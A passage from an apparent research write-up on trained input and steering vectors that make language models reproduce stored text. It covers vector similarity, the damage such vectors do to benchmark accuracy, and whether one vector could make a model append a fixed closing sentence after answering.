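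The trained and averaged vectors had very low cosine similarity. A trained vector was no closer to the averaged vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Yet the averaged vectors also worked well in early layers. Retraining from a different random start produced a vector with low similarity to the first.

Several nearly unrelated directions can therefore have the same effect, so another vector might work even if the averaged one fails. The comparison is limited because a function is a concept the model has already learned, whereas a closing sentence is an exact string.

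Many different vectors can produce the same text, which also makes it hard to predict a vector from a sentence. Kuratov and colleagues found that vectors trained on the same 64-token text could be about as far apart as vectors for different texts, and every line they examined between two working vectors passed through points that produced errors. *CoRoVA* (2025) describes an attempt to train a network to predict such vectors from an encoding of the text. The network could fit only a small set of examples, and a slight change to a vector often made the language model write a completely different text.

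The GPT-2 vectors, by contrast, formed tight clusters by sentence and could be averaged within a cluster. This may be because Subramani and colleagues added their vectors in the middle layers, while the later work used input vectors. If so, the middle layers would be the better place for a network such as HyperSteer to supply a new sentence.

### Answering first and closing afterwards

So a vector trained on one known sentence has enough capacity to hold it. But nearly all these vectors make the model start writing the stored text at once. We don't know whether a vector that makes GPT-2 open with "Naomi thanks you for reading." could let the model answer a question about Messi first.

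There is some evidence that a vector encoding a text can interfere with a model's answers. Tarasov and colleagues trained vectors to reproduce the text of multiple-choice questions, then placed each vector in front of the question it encoded. The model could still read the whole question, and nothing in the vector conflicted with it, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge that required a written answer, accuracy fell almost to zero. A random vector in the same position did little harm.

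They then blocked attention to the vector, starting with the earliest layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored accuracy on HellaSwag but ruined the model's ability to reproduce the text. The vector seems to deliver its content and disrupt the model's other work in the same early layers.

However, the training rewarded only exact reproduction and never penalized damage to anything else. A vector trained on complete answers that all end with the same sentence might do less damage.

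One experiment comes closer to what the End Checker requires, showing that a model can begin reproducing stored words long after the vector. Tarasov and colleagues placed 128 to 1,024 tokens of ordinary text after the vector and trained the vector to make the model produce only what came next. In SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the vector held about 350 to 360 tokens of the continuation, however long the ordinary text was. With no ordinary text, it held 335.

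But the researchers supplied the visible text, so the model didn't have to write it under the vector's influence. They also trained each vector for only one text. For the End Checker, the same vector would have to work with any query while the model wrote the answer itself. Testing this would mean training one vector on answers to many different queries, with every answer ending in the same sentence, then trying it on new queries.

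Even if a single vector worked, each new sentence would need its own training run. Kuratov and colleagues' runs took from a dozen seconds to 20 minutes on one graphics card, depending on the model and the length of the text.
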